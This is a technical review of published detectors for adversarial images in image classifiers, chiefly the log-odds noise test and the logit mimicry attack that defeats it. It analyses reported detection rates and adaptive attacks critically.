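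Roth and colleagues also argue from proximity. With PGD at 8/255, the distance from an adversarial image to its original was on average only 0.075 of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. They infer that noise should move the features towards the original class more than towards any other. This is rather weak evidence, because random noise is nearly at right angles to the line between the two images and so usually moves the adversarial image farther from its original. Whether the features move back towards the original class depends on the network.

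The word "surrounded" also needs qualifying. When Roth and colleagues added more and more noise to adversarial images, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class except the wrong one, but it never became the highest. Classifying a noisy copy would therefore not generally recover the right label. Cao and Gong did recover most labels by voting over noisy copies, but their CW images at κ = 0 were much closer to the boundary than PGD images usually are.

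Later measurements support the claim that adversarial images are less stable, but not always the claim about the true class. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured how much Gaussian noise an image can take before fewer than 70% of its noisy copies keep its label. On MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial images tolerated significantly less noise than natural ones. However, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the most likely class around an adversarial image was often a third "background" class rather than the original or adversarial one.

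A shift towards a third class does not hurt detection, because the test flags a large shift towards any class. But the basic correction rule would choose the third class instead of the true one. Logistic regression could still recover the true class by learning that a certain pattern of scores usually comes from, say, an attacked dog picture, so good corrected accuracy with logistic regression is not direct evidence that the true class surrounds the image.

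### Detection and correction rates

For the main experiments, Roth and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks with 20 steps of L∞ PGD. They used the smallest perturbation limit at which almost all attacks succeeded, which was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The attacker knew the classifier but did not account for the detector.

| Dataset | Network | False positive rate | Detection rate |
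|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The test works very well against this attack. The false positive rate on two networks exceeded the 1% the thresholds were meant to guarantee, which can happen when a defender sets thresholds on one sample of images and applies them to another. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 made almost no difference. PGD keeps increasing the wrong class's lead, so there is no reason for more steps to make its images look more like benign ones.

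Weaker attacks could be a problem, because a smaller perturbation is harder to detect. Roth and colleagues weakened the attack in two ways, by lowering ε and by setting a random part of the perturbation to zero. The detection rate fell, but so did the share of images that fooled the classifier, and the accuracy after correction stayed roughly constant.

The next table compares the corrected accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the accuracy of the undefended networks and of adversarially trained ones. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on PGD images.

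| Network | No defence | Log-odds test with correction | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 96.2% / 2.6% | 96.0% / 92.7% | 87.3% / 55.2% |
| 7-layer network | 93.8% / 3.9% | 93.6% / 89.5% | 82.2% / 44.4% |
| 4-layer network | 73.5% / 14.5% | 71.0% / 67.6% | 68.2% / 40.4% |

Correction recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and, on the two larger networks, lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.2 points. On the 4-layer network, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points, although the detector flagged only 1.4% of clean images. Relabelling 1.4% of the images can't lower accuracy by more than 1.4 points, so the two figures probably come from different samples or settings.

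The comparison with adversarial training, in which the log-odds test appears far better, is unfair. The attack on the adversarially trained network uses that network's gradients and so targets the whole defence, while the attack on the log-odds test uses only the classifier's gradients and ignores the detector. A fair comparison would use an adaptive attack, under which the two defences' results are much closer. Roth and colleagues' PGD may also have been somewhat weak. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% accuracy under a twenty-step attack for an adversarially trained network with the same clean accuracy of 87.3%, almost ten points below the 55.2% in the table.

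### Other attacks and other detectors

Roth and colleagues trained the logistic regression on L∞ PGD images, so they also tested the 7-layer network against two attacks not used in that training. They allowed a false positive rate of up to 5% in these tests.

| Attack | False positive rate | Detection rate | Corrected accuracy, clean | Corrected accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD | 1.0% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
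| L2 CW | 4.8% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 77.9% |

Changing from L∞ to L2 made no real difference, but the CW attack reduced performance by more than the paper's phrase "only a slight decrease in performance" suggests. The detection rate was 3.4 points lower than for L∞ PGD on the same network, and the detector flagged six times as many benign images. At the original false positive rate of 0.8%, it would presumably have detected fewer CW images, though the paper does not give that number.

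CW images are probably harder to detect because the wrong class barely leads the true class, so noise has to put the true class well ahead to shift the log-odds as much as it does on a PGD image.

Feature squeezing, which detects adversarial images by comparing each image with simplified copies of itself, has the opposite weakness. Roth and colleagues quote its published results on CIFAR-10, where it caught all L2 CW images but only 55% of L∞ PGD images at a false positive rate below 5%. On ImageNet it caught 64% of PGD images at a false positive rate of 5%, while the log-odds test caught about 99% at a false positive rate of 1%. The two groups used different networks, so small differences mean little, but gaps of 35 to 44 points are hard to attribute to the networks. The results show that a detector can do well on one standard attack and badly on another, even when neither attacker tries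 to avoid detection.

### The adaptive attack in the 2019 paper

Roth and colleagues also designed an attack for an adversary who knows about the test. It combines PGD with EOT, so that each step increases the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise drawn from the detector's distribution. With 20 steps, this takes 2,000 gradient computations per image instead of 20. The attack reduced the undefended wide ResNet's accuracy to 2.8%, about the same as ordinary PGD. The results with the detector, again set to allow a false positive rate of up to 5%, were as follows.

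| Network | False positive rate | Detection rate | Corrected accuracy, clean | Corrected accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 4.5% | 71.4% | 91.7% | 56.0% |
| 7-layer network | 2.8% | 75.5% | 91.2% | 56.6% |
| 4-layer network | 4.1% | 81.3% | 69.0% | 56.5% |

On the wide ResNet, the detection rate fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, while the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 4.5%. A service that receives a million benign images would therefore get 45,000 false alarms instead of 2,000. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann nevertheless state in their introduction that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

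These are the figures to compare with adversarial training. Under attack, the wide ResNet is 56.0% accurate with the log-odds test and 55.2% with adversarial training, so the large advantage in the earlier table has disappeared. The test still has better clean accuracy, 91.7% against 87.3%, and a clear lead under attack on the two smaller networks. It would be a respectable defence on these results, but a stronger attack exists.

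There is some doubt about which attack produced the figures, because two versions of Roth and colleagues' paper describe different attacks but report exactly the same results. In the first version, from February 2019, the attacker runs PGD separately on many noisy copies of the original and averages the resulting adversarial images. In the final version, from May, the attacker instead uses the average loss over 100 noisy copies. These procedures are quite different, because the average of many images, each tuned to its own noise draw, need not be a good solution for the average loss.

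Whichever procedure they used, the goal was to make the classifier wrong under noise. The test measures something else. For the true class, the shift can be written as a difference between two leads of the wrong class over the true one:

shift = lead without noise − average lead with noise

Averaging the loss over noisy copies increases the lead with noise. The objective does not include the lead without noise, so the attack does not limit it. That lead will usually grow too, because the image without noise lies in the middle of the noisy copies. Tramèr and colleagues identify this as the flaw in the attack. EOT makes the images more robust to noise, but PGD still leaves the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label.

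Another example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. It keeps the benign mean of 0.4, the standard deviation of 0.6 and the threshold of 2 from the cat example.

| Adversarial image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shift | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 20 | 10 | 10 | 16.0 | yes |
| PGD with EOT | 22 | 17 | 5 | 7.7 | yes |
| Modest lead, stable | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | no |

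EOT has halved the shift, and the classifier is confidently wrong on the noisy copies, but the score is still far above the threshold. The image with the modest lead would pass, but the attack would never stop at it, because the attack maximizes cross-entropy, which grows roughly in step with the wrong class's lead. The average loss is about 17 for the image from PGD with EOT and about 2 for the image with the modest lead. Running the attack for longer is likely to move the result even farther from the kind of image that passes. The attacks of July 2019 and 2020 succeeded by changing the objective.

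Roth and colleagues did try an attack that included the shift, by backpropagating through the statistical test itself. They mention in a parenthesis that it worked less well than the noise-averaged loss. They give neither the loss function nor any results for the attack through the test, so we can't tell whether the idea failed or only the implementation.

Roth and colleagues also compare their 71.4% detection rate with 2% for the dropout detector, which Carlini and Wagner had fooled with 98% of their adaptive CW examples. They call the setting comparable, and both attacks did average over the defender's randomness. But Carlini and Wagner were attacking someone else's detector, with a loss that stops rewarding confidence once the wrong class leads by κ, while Roth and colleagues were attacking their own, with a loss that always rewards more confidence. The difference in detection rates may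 therefore be due more to the attacks than to the detectors.

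## The logit mimicry attack of July 2019

Less than two months after Roth and colleagues presented the log-odds test, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) described an attack that gets nearly all of its adversarial images past it. Hosseini and colleagues first strengthened the detector to make better use of the same logits, so the attack had to beat that version too. The attack searches for an adversarial image whose logits, with and without noise, match those of a typical image of the wrong class, rather than pursuing the usual goal of making the classifier as wrong as possible.

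### A small network in place of the formula

The log-odds test measures only how far noise shifts the log-odds, not the size of the logits. Suppose a picture has logits of 40 for cat and 5 for dog, and noise hardly changes either. The shift is close to zero, so the picture passes, even if no benign picture of a cat has a cat logit above 20.

The detector that Hosseini and colleagues built keeps this information. It runs the classifier on the image and on noisy copies of it, which gives ten logits for the image itself and ten averages over the noisy copies. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units uses these 20 numbers to classify the image as adversarial or not. The log-odds test computes all its scores from the same 20 numbers, so the network could learn that test's rule if there were no better one. However, the defender has to train the network on adversarial images, and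 it may learn patterns specific to one attack.

Training a detector on logits was already a known idea. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, trained a three-layer network only on logits computed without added noise. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the area under the ROC curve was 0.979 against the Basic Iterative Method, a close relative of PGD, but only 0.890 against DeepFool, whose images usually end near the decision boundary. They did not try an adaptive attack.

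What such a network learns depends on the attack and the classifier. Aigrain and Detyniecki found that attacked MNIST digits had lower logits on average than benign digits. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) reports the opposite for ImageNet, where PGD usually raised an image's average logit. Adversarial images therefore don't seem to share a single logit pattern, and an attacker who knows which patterns the defender looks for can try to avoid them.

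### Logit profiles and the mimicry loss

Hosseini and colleagues describe what the attacker should imitate with a logit profile for each class. The profile of class t has two parts:

m_t = the average of z(x) over benign images of class t

n_t = the average of z(x + η) over benign images of class t and over the noise

Each part is a list of ten logits, so the profiles of all ten CIFAR-10 classes amount to only 200 numbers. The attacker computes them once, from the classifier and a supply of ordinary images. To make a picture of a dog pass as a cat, the attack then searches within the limit ε for an image x′ that minimises

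w_1 · distance( z(x′), m_cat ) + w_2 · distance( E[z(x′ + η)], n_cat )

The loss gives a weight of 0.25 to the first distance, for the clean logits, and 0.75 to the second, for the noisy ones. The weights matter only when the attacker has to accept a worse match on one set of logits to get a better match on the other. If some image within the limit matched both exactly, its loss would be zero whatever the weights.

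Matching both parts removes everything the log-odds test measures. Write z̄(x′) for the average noisy logits. For an image with the label t, the average shift towards another class i is

[z̄_i(x′) − z̄_t(x′)] − [z_i(x′) − z_t(x′)]

If the image matches the profile, this becomes

[n_{t,i} − n_{t,t}] − [m_{t,i} − m_{t,t}]

which is the average shift of benign images of class t. The test subtracts precisely this average, μ_{t,i}, before it compares a shift with its threshold. A perfect mimic therefore has a score of zero for every class, assuming that attacker and defender average over similar images and the same kind of noise. The small network has nothing to go on either, since all 20 of its inputs have typical values for a cat.

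Both terms are necessary. The next table continues the earlier cat example with invented numbers. Benign cat pictures have a mean shift of 0.4 towards dog, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the threshold is 2. The pictures in the last three rows are actually of dogs.

| Picture labelled "cat" | Clean logits (cat, dog) | Average noisy logits (cat, dog) | Shift towards dog | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
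| Profile of benign cats | 8.0, 5.0 | 7.8, 5.2 | 0.4 | 0 | no |
| Matches the clean part only | 8.0, 5.0 | 6.5, 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | yes |
| Matches the noisy part only | 14.0, 3.0 | 7.8, 5.2 | 8.4 | 13.3 | yes |
| Nearly matches both | 8.2, 4.9 | 7.9, 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | no |

The picture in the third row has the same weakness as PGD with EOT, in that its lead is too large when no noise is added. The mimicry loss penalises a lead that is too large as much as one that is too small.

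The attacker needs to know the distribution of the noise, as with EOT, but not any thresholds or the small network's weights, because the mimicry loss doesn't include them.

Earlier attacks had also imitated a network's response to another image. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) traces such attacks to work by Sabour and colleagues in 2016, and treats logit matching as one of the standard losses an attacker can try. Tramèr and colleagues independently developed a similar attack on the log-odds test and published it in 2020.

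### What the two detectors caught

Hosseini and colleagues attacked a ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using 50 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each detector used one of four noise sizes between 0.01 and 10, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. A noise size of 0.1 is about 13 levels out of 255. A noise size of 10 is five times the whole pixel range, so it almost completely hides the image.

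| Adversarial images | What the attack optimises | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CW, κ = 50 | the wrong class's lead, up to 50 | about 96% with adequate noise |
| Noise-averaged attack | the usual objective, averaged over noisy copies | down to 3.6% for the log-odds test (noise 0.1, false positive rate 1%) |
| Mimicry | the distance to both parts of the profile | at most 2.2% for the log-odds test and 1.6% for the small network (false positive rate 5%) |

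The detectors flagged 5% of benign images but at most 2.2% of the adversarial images made with the mimicry attack, which is less than half the rate. Flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught more of the adversarial ones.

This is probably a side effect of aiming at averages. Benign pictures of cats vary, and the ones with the most unusual logits account for the false positives. The attack moves an image's logits toward the average, so they may be more typical than those of most real cat pictures. Logits that match the average almost perfectly are themselves unusual, which could help a defender spot the attack, but neither detector had learned to look for this.

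The 96% for ordinary CW examples needs careful interpretation because they were made with κ = 50 instead of 0, so the wrong class leads by a wide margin, as it does in PGD examples. The small network detected 97.8% of these CW examples even at noise 0.01, which is about one pixel level and barely changes the logits, so it must have detected most of them from the clean logits.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, had just described this kind of image. They attacked an ImageNet network with CW at κ = 40 and followed the logits through 100 steps. The probability of the target class reached 100% early on and could go no higher, while its logit continued to grow. They proposed flagging any image whose largest logit exceeds

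Q_3 + k · (Q_3 − Q_1)

where Q_1 and Q_3 are the lower and upper quartiles for benign training images of that class. On CIFAR-10, with k = 2, this flagged only 0.6% of benign images. Such a threshold needs no noise at all, and an attacker can pass it simply by stopping earlier.

Very strong noise turns the log-odds test into much the same thing. If the noise wipes out the image, the average noisy logits are nearly the same whatever the image was. Call them c. The shift towards class i is then

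(c_i − c_y) + (z_y(x) − z_i(x))

The first bracket depends only on the pair of classes, so differences between images come from the second, which is the predicted class's lead without noise. At noise 10 the test therefore mostly measures confidence. Good detection of κ = 50 examples at this setting is weak evidence about whether adversarial images are fragile.

The middle row of the table, at noise 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, is a problem for both papers. Roth and colleagues had also attacked their test by averaging over noise, and they still detected 71.4% of the images on their wide ResNet. Hosseini and colleagues found that noise averaging without any matching could reduce the detection rate to 3.6%, which suggests that the attacker hardly needs mimicry at this setting. But noise averaging alone was much less effective at the other settings, whereas mimicry worked at all of them,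 which is the better argument for controlling both sets of logits.

It is hard to say why the two noise-averaged attacks differed so much. The classifiers and detectors were both different. Roth and colleagues combined many types and sizes of noise by majority vote, while Hosseini and colleagues tested each size separately. An attack that succeeds only at noise 0.1 would probably fail against a vote that included other sizes. The separate tests also leave the evidence for mimicry incomplete, because a low detection rate at each of four noise sizes does not prove that one image can pass at all four. To do that, an image would have to match four noisy profiles instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the version of the detector with several noise sources.

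### Retraining the detector

A defender who learns of the mimicry attack can train the small network on mimicry examples. When Hosseini and colleagues did this, the new detector caught 62.7% of such examples. It had presumably learned some regularity in the images, perhaps that they were too close to the average or that errors remained where the match was imperfect.

They then attacked the retrained detector directly. The mimicry loss aims at a fixed target, the class profile, so it does not adjust when the detector is retrained. The new attack targets the detector itself, so it can avoid regions the detector has learned to flag, and detection fell to 1.7%. Roth and colleagues had reported that their own attempt to attack through the detector worked poorly, but the small network is easy to differentiate, and the approach worked very well here.

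Hosseini and colleagues went on to retrain the detector for 25 rounds against an attacker who adapted to it.

| Detector | Mimicry examples caught | Examples made against that detector caught |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on mimicry examples | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| After 25 rounds of retraining | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Retraining improved detection by 1.2 percentage points against an attacker who targeted the current detector. The larger improvement in the middle column was against an attack that was by then 25 rounds out of date.

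The geometry helps explain the failure. Each image corresponds to a point in a 20-dimensional space, with one dimension for each number the detector receives. With a false positive rate of 5%, the detector must accept 95% of the benign points, so it can reject only small parts of the region where benign images lie. Each round of retraining makes the detector reject some of the points where the last attack ended up, but the attacker needs only one point that the detector still accepts and that some image within the perturbation limit ε can reach. As long as adversarial images within this limit can reach most of the benign region, moving the detector's boundary inside that region won't stop the attack.

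Adversarial training, a similar kind of retraining, does make classifiers more robust. But it can change the whole network, including how the network turns pixels into features. In the logit contest, only the small network on top could be trained. The classifier stayed fixed, so the set of logits that an attacker could produce stayed the same.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiments strongly support the narrower claim that, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a detector based on average clean and noisy logits does not stop an attacker who controls both. The general claim rests on one network, one dataset and one detector design.

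The detector averages the noisy logits, which discards their spread, so two images can have the same 20 numbers even if one has steady logits and the other's vary widely from draw to draw. A detector could also use the variance, or the averages at several noise sizes. Each addition would give the attacker another quantity to match. Nothing in the 2019 results suggests that an attacker couldn't match them, but Hosseini and colleagues did not test this.

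Later experiments make the dependence on one dataset less worrying. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked two detectors that use only clean logits or the probabilities computed from them. One flags low confidence, and the other uses an "energy" score that combines all the logits. Under attacks limited to 8/255 and aimed at each detector's own score, the two detectors caught between 0.03% and 2.4% of adversarial images on three datasets at a false positive rate of 5%. Random flagging would catch 5%, so both detectors did worse than chance, as with mimicry. The classifier was a ResNet-18, so the weakness is not limited to the ResNet-56 used in 2019. Neither detector used noise, so the results apply to only half of the information used in the 2019 design.

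The choice of network is a more serious limitation, because mimicry requires that a small change to the pixels can produce almost any logits the attacker wants. Ordinary networks seem to allow this. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took pairs of unrelated ImageNet pictures and changed the first until its features in the network's second-to-last layer matched those of the second. In a standard ResNet-50, they could get close to the target features with almost no visible change to the first picture. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a close match required a perturbation much larger than those used in training.

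Matching features is harder than matching logits. The logits are a linear function of the features, so any image that matches the features also matches the logits, but many sets of features give the same ten logits. The results of Engstrom and colleagues therefore show that mimicry ought to be easy on standard networks, but only suggest that it is harder on adversarially trained ones. Hosseini and colleagues did not attack a detector on an adversarially trained classifier.

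One later experiment comes close to this missing test. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) combined two checks. One measures how unstable the classifier's output is under learned transformations of the image, and the other examines the classifier's inner layers. On CIFAR-10, they ran PGD at 8/255 against the classifier and detector together. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack failed to get a wrong label past the detector for 21% to 23% of the images an ordinary classifier originally labelled correctly, and for about 93% with an adversarially trained classifier.

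The gap is large and suggests that the choice of classifier matters a great deal. But 93% is only an upper limit on the true robustness, since a better attack could lower the figure. The attack added a multiple of the detector's score to the classification loss, and the experiment covered only three multiples. Yun and colleagues call for stronger attacks with more restarts. The transformations also differ from random noise, and the inner-layer test makes it impossible to tell how much of the 93% came from the output.

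The 2019 conclusion does not cover detectors that receive the whole image, and retraining has worked better for them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second network, initially a copy of the classifier, on images made to fool both networks. Their detector flags an image if the second network gives the classifier's label too little probability. Against attacks that targeted both networks under the 8/255 limit, the detector caught 39% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and up to 47% on another dataset, at a false positive rate of about 5%. Without the training on adaptive attacks, the area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

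Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, likewise left the classifier unchanged and retrained only the detector, using images made to fool both. They report significant improvements on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of house-number photographs. In both cases the detector learns from thousands of pixel values and can develop its own features, which are harder for an attacker to control than the classifier's logits.

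Even so, a 39% detection rate misses most attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far switched to a CW attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, which the second network had not been trained on, the network caught only 2.7% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10, about the same as the logit detector after its 25 rounds.

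## Two more noise tests from 2019

The mimicry attack matches average logits, and two other noise tests from 2019 measure more than averages. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2019) described a detector that uses the spread of the noise responses. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019) conceded that an attacker can easily pass a noise check, so they also measured how many gradient steps it takes to change an image's label.

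### Quantiles of the noise response

The detector that Huang and colleagues built starts from the probability of the predicted class y and measures what share of it each noise draw removes:

r(η) = [p_y(x) − p_y(x + η)] / p_y(x)

If noise lowers the probability of "cat" from 87.6% to 74.3%, r is 0.15. The detector computes r for m noise draws, for instance 50, and takes 17 quantiles of the results, from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile in steps of five percentage points. (90% of the draws fall below the 90% quantile.) A support vector machine, a standard type of small classifier, turns the 17 numbers into a score, and the detector flags the image if the score is above a threshold. The defender has to train this classifier on adversarial images.

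Two images with the same average r can have different quantiles. Suppose one image loses a tenth of its probability in every draw, while another loses nothing in 40 of 50 draws and half in the other ten. Both have an average r of 0.1, but the 90% quantile is 0.1 for the first image and 0.5 for the second.

Using probabilities is a weakness, though. When the classifier is very sure of its label, r stays close to zero even if noise causes a large shift in the log-odds, which the log-odds test would register. An attacker may therefore benefit against the quantile detector from making the classifier extremely confident, whereas that confidence is what lets the log-odds test detect PGD images.

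Huang and colleagues call the method model-agnostic because the detector needs only the classifier's outputs. But their best results also depend on noise augmentation, which means retraining the classifier on noisy images so that its outputs for benign images change less when noise is added. Retraining with σ = 0.05 lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points. At a false positive rate of 5%, it raised the share of CW images detected on CIFAR-10 from about 77% to 98.7%.

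### The argument from small perturbations

The theoretical argument uses the fact that an adversarial image is never far from its original. If the decision boundary is flat and separates the two images, the adversarial one can be at most ‖δ‖ past it, where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the perturbation. Huang and colleagues take the worst case, in which the boundary passes through the original at right angles to δ. The probability that one noise draw carries the adversarial image back across is then

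1 − Φ(‖δ‖ / σ)

and the probability that at least one of m draws does so is 1 − Φ(‖δ‖ / σ)^m. If a single draw succeeds with probability 1/m or more, at least one of the m draws succeeds with probability of at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This holds for every perturbation up to

‖δ‖ = κσ, where κ = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/m)

With 50 draws, κ is 2.05. The noise on CIFAR-10 had σ = 0.05, so the argument covers perturbations up to an L2 size of about 0.10.

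That is a very small perturbation. The usual L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 size of up to 1.74, about 17 times as large. To cover a perturbation of that size with 50 draws, the defender would need noise with σ = 0.85 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure the picture.

An image can also cross the boundary once without being detected. One crossing in 50 draws affects only the top 2% of the results, and the highest quantile the detector uses is 90%. Around five draws would have to cross before that quantile changed, which in the same linear model requires the image to be within 1.28σ, or 0.064, of the boundary. The probability can fall noticeably without a change of label, so the detector may catch images that never cross, but the crossing argument wouldn't explain its success on those images.

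Huang and colleagues report that detection on CIFAR-10 stayed steady up to an L2 size of about 0.1 and then declined roughly linearly, which they take as confirmation of the theory. Their main results fit the theory less well. The detector caught 98.7% of CW images with an L2 size of 0.29, nearly three times the theoretical limit, but only 82.6% of images from the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) with a size of 0.05, half the limit. This is probably because detection depends on how far an image is past the boundary rather than on the perturbation's total size. CW perturbations are larger, but they leave the image only just past the boundary.

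### Results on three datasets

The next table shows areas under the ROC curve against attackers who did not know about the detector, without noise augmentation. Each cell lists the quantile detector's score first and feature squeezing's second, and Huang and colleagues measured both.

| Dataset | Network | BIM (L∞) | DeepFool (L2) | CW (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.986 / 0.997 | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.998 / 0.995 |
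| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.928 / 0.897 | 0.984 / 0.898 | 0.957 / 0.916 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.919 / 0.461 | 0.910 / 0.898 | 0.869 / 0.827 |

The quantile detector was clearly better on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet its performance against BIM did not collapse as feature squeezing's did. An area of 0.869 still means many errors, and Huang and colleagues do not report ImageNet detection rates at a fixed false positive rate.

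The detector also worked well on attacks it had not seen in training. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on BIM images caught 95% of CW images at a 5% false positive rate. Across all 49 pairings of training attack and test attack, the lowest detection rate was 72%. Images made to fool a different network were mostly easier to detect. A detector trained on single-step attacks caught at least 96% of them, except those from one attack that changes relatively few pixels, of which it caught 79% or 52%, depending on the network.

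However, the CIFAR-10 results under an L∞ limit come from an extremely weak attack. The limit was 0.001, which is a quarter of one colour level on the usual scale and about a thirtieth of 8/255. Saving such an image in an ordinary file would round the perturbation away. Huang and colleagues also kept only the attacks that succeeded, so with this limit the test set consisted of images that started and ended close to the boundary, which is the easiest case for a noise test.

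### What the four adaptations targeted

Huang and colleagues describe the method in their abstract as resilient to CW attacks "with four adversarial adaptations", but they applied one of the four, EOT, to BIM and DeepFool, not to CW.

| Adaptation | Base attack | Does the objective include the detector? | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger perturbation | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, CW | no | falls steadily above an L2 size of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) |
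| Higher confidence | CW | no | 83.7% (CIFAR-10) |
| Averaging over noise (EOT) | BIM, DeepFool | no | 94.0% to 100% (MNIST and CIFAR-10) |
| Detector loss | CW | yes | 95.6% (MNIST only) |

FGSM is the single-step fast gradient sign method. Only the detector loss made the attack search for images that the detector would accept. The other three adaptations changed the adversarial image in a general way and left it to chance whether the detector would flag it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) includes this among six common reasons why an attack fails against a defence that may be weak. The attacker in effect optimises against a substitute system without the detector, so the result may not fool the real one.

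For the higher-confidence attack, Huang and colleagues raised the average probability of the wrong class from 0.73 to 0.97, and detection fell by about 12 points. A probability of 0.97 is a log-odds lead of only about 3.5 over all other classes combined, and PGD at the usual limit typically produces a much larger lead. Since r loses sensitivity as the probability approaches 1, the obvious next experiment was to raise the confidence further, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

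EOT improved detection in only one of four comparisons, although Huang and colleagues write that it made detection even better. The detection rate rose from 91.2% to 96.7% for BIM on CIFAR-10, but fell from 99.6% to 94.0% for BIM on MNIST and from 99.8% to 94.4% for DeepFool on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 100% for DeepFool on MNIST. With a limit of 0.001, the BIM attack on CIFAR-10 could hardly move images well past the boundary, so this one favourable result probably reflects the limit more than the detector.

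The fourth adaptation follows a method of Carlini and Wagner. It starts from an ordinary CW image and then minimises

‖δ‖ + α · J_F(x + δ) + β · J_D(x + δ)

where J_F is the loss for fooling the classifier and J_D grows with the detector's score. This is the right kind of objective, but the attack needs the gradient of J_D, and Huang and colleagues thought that random noise and quantiles made it too hard to compute directly. They estimated it numerically, by raising and lowering one pixel at a time by a tiny amount and comparing the two values of J_D. On an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and 50 noise draws, a single attack step takes 78,400 runs of the classifier, so they did not try it on larger images.

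The estimate was also mostly noise. J_D varied by about 0.018 between evaluations of the same image, because every evaluation used new noise draws. If the pixel changes by 0.0001 in each direction, a random difference of 0.018 becomes an error of 90 in the gradient, and an attack that follows such a gradient moves at random.

An attacker could get around both obstacles. Using the same noise draws for both evaluations would cancel most of the random difference. Better still, the attacker could skip the numerical estimate and backpropagate through the whole detector. Once the draws are fixed, each quantile is one of the 50 sorted values of r, or a blend of two neighbours, so its gradient can be computed from the gradients of those values. The support vector machine is also smooth. Backpropagation averaged over several sets of draws would take a few hundred gradient computations per step instead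 of 78,400 runs. The 95.6% is therefore very weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a competent attack of this type.

### A noise check and a count of gradient steps

Hu and colleagues, at Cornell and Ohio State, took it for granted that a white-box attacker can average over the noise and pass a noise check. Their own check adds Gaussian noise and sums the absolute changes in all the class probabilities:

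Δ = Σ_i |p_i(x) − p_i(x + η)|

The sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities is 0 if nothing changes and at most 2. If probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6% change to 74.3%, 24.7% and 1.0%, the sum is about 0.27. Hu and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.1 on ImageNet (about 25 colour levels) and σ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, chosen so that predictions on benign images would hardly change.

The detector then attacks the image itself. It runs PGD on whatever image it has received and counts the steps until the label changes. K_t is the number of steps needed to reach a chosen target class, and K_u the number needed to reach any other class. The detector rejects the image if

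Δ > T_Δ or K_t > T_t or K_u > T_u

where the three values of T are thresholds. So an image has to be hard to disturb with random noise and easy to disturb with a deliberate attack. This seems backwards at first, since the detector treats vulnerability to attack as a sign that the image is genuine. But on an ordinary network almost every benign photograph has this weakness, and the detector uses it as a signature.

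The next table shows why the combination helps. It adds step counts to the earlier linear example with σ = 0.1, where each gradient step moves the image 0.1 towards the boundary. In this example, the detector rejects an image if noise flips its label more than 1% of the time or if it needs more than ten steps.

| Image | Distance from the boundary | Flip probability | Steps to change the label | Result |
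|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.5 | about 1 in 3.5 million | 5 | accepted |
| Adversarial, just past the boundary | 0.05 | about 31% | 1 | rejected for its noise response |
| Adversarial, deep in the wrong class | 3.0 | practically zero | 30 | rejected for its step count |

An attacker who only wants an image to be stable under noise has no reason to stop early, because every further step into the wrong class makes it more stable. Each step also increases the distance the image must move to leave that class. An image deep inside the wrong class therefore passes the noise check easily, but it can be distinguished from a benign photograph because it is harder to attack.

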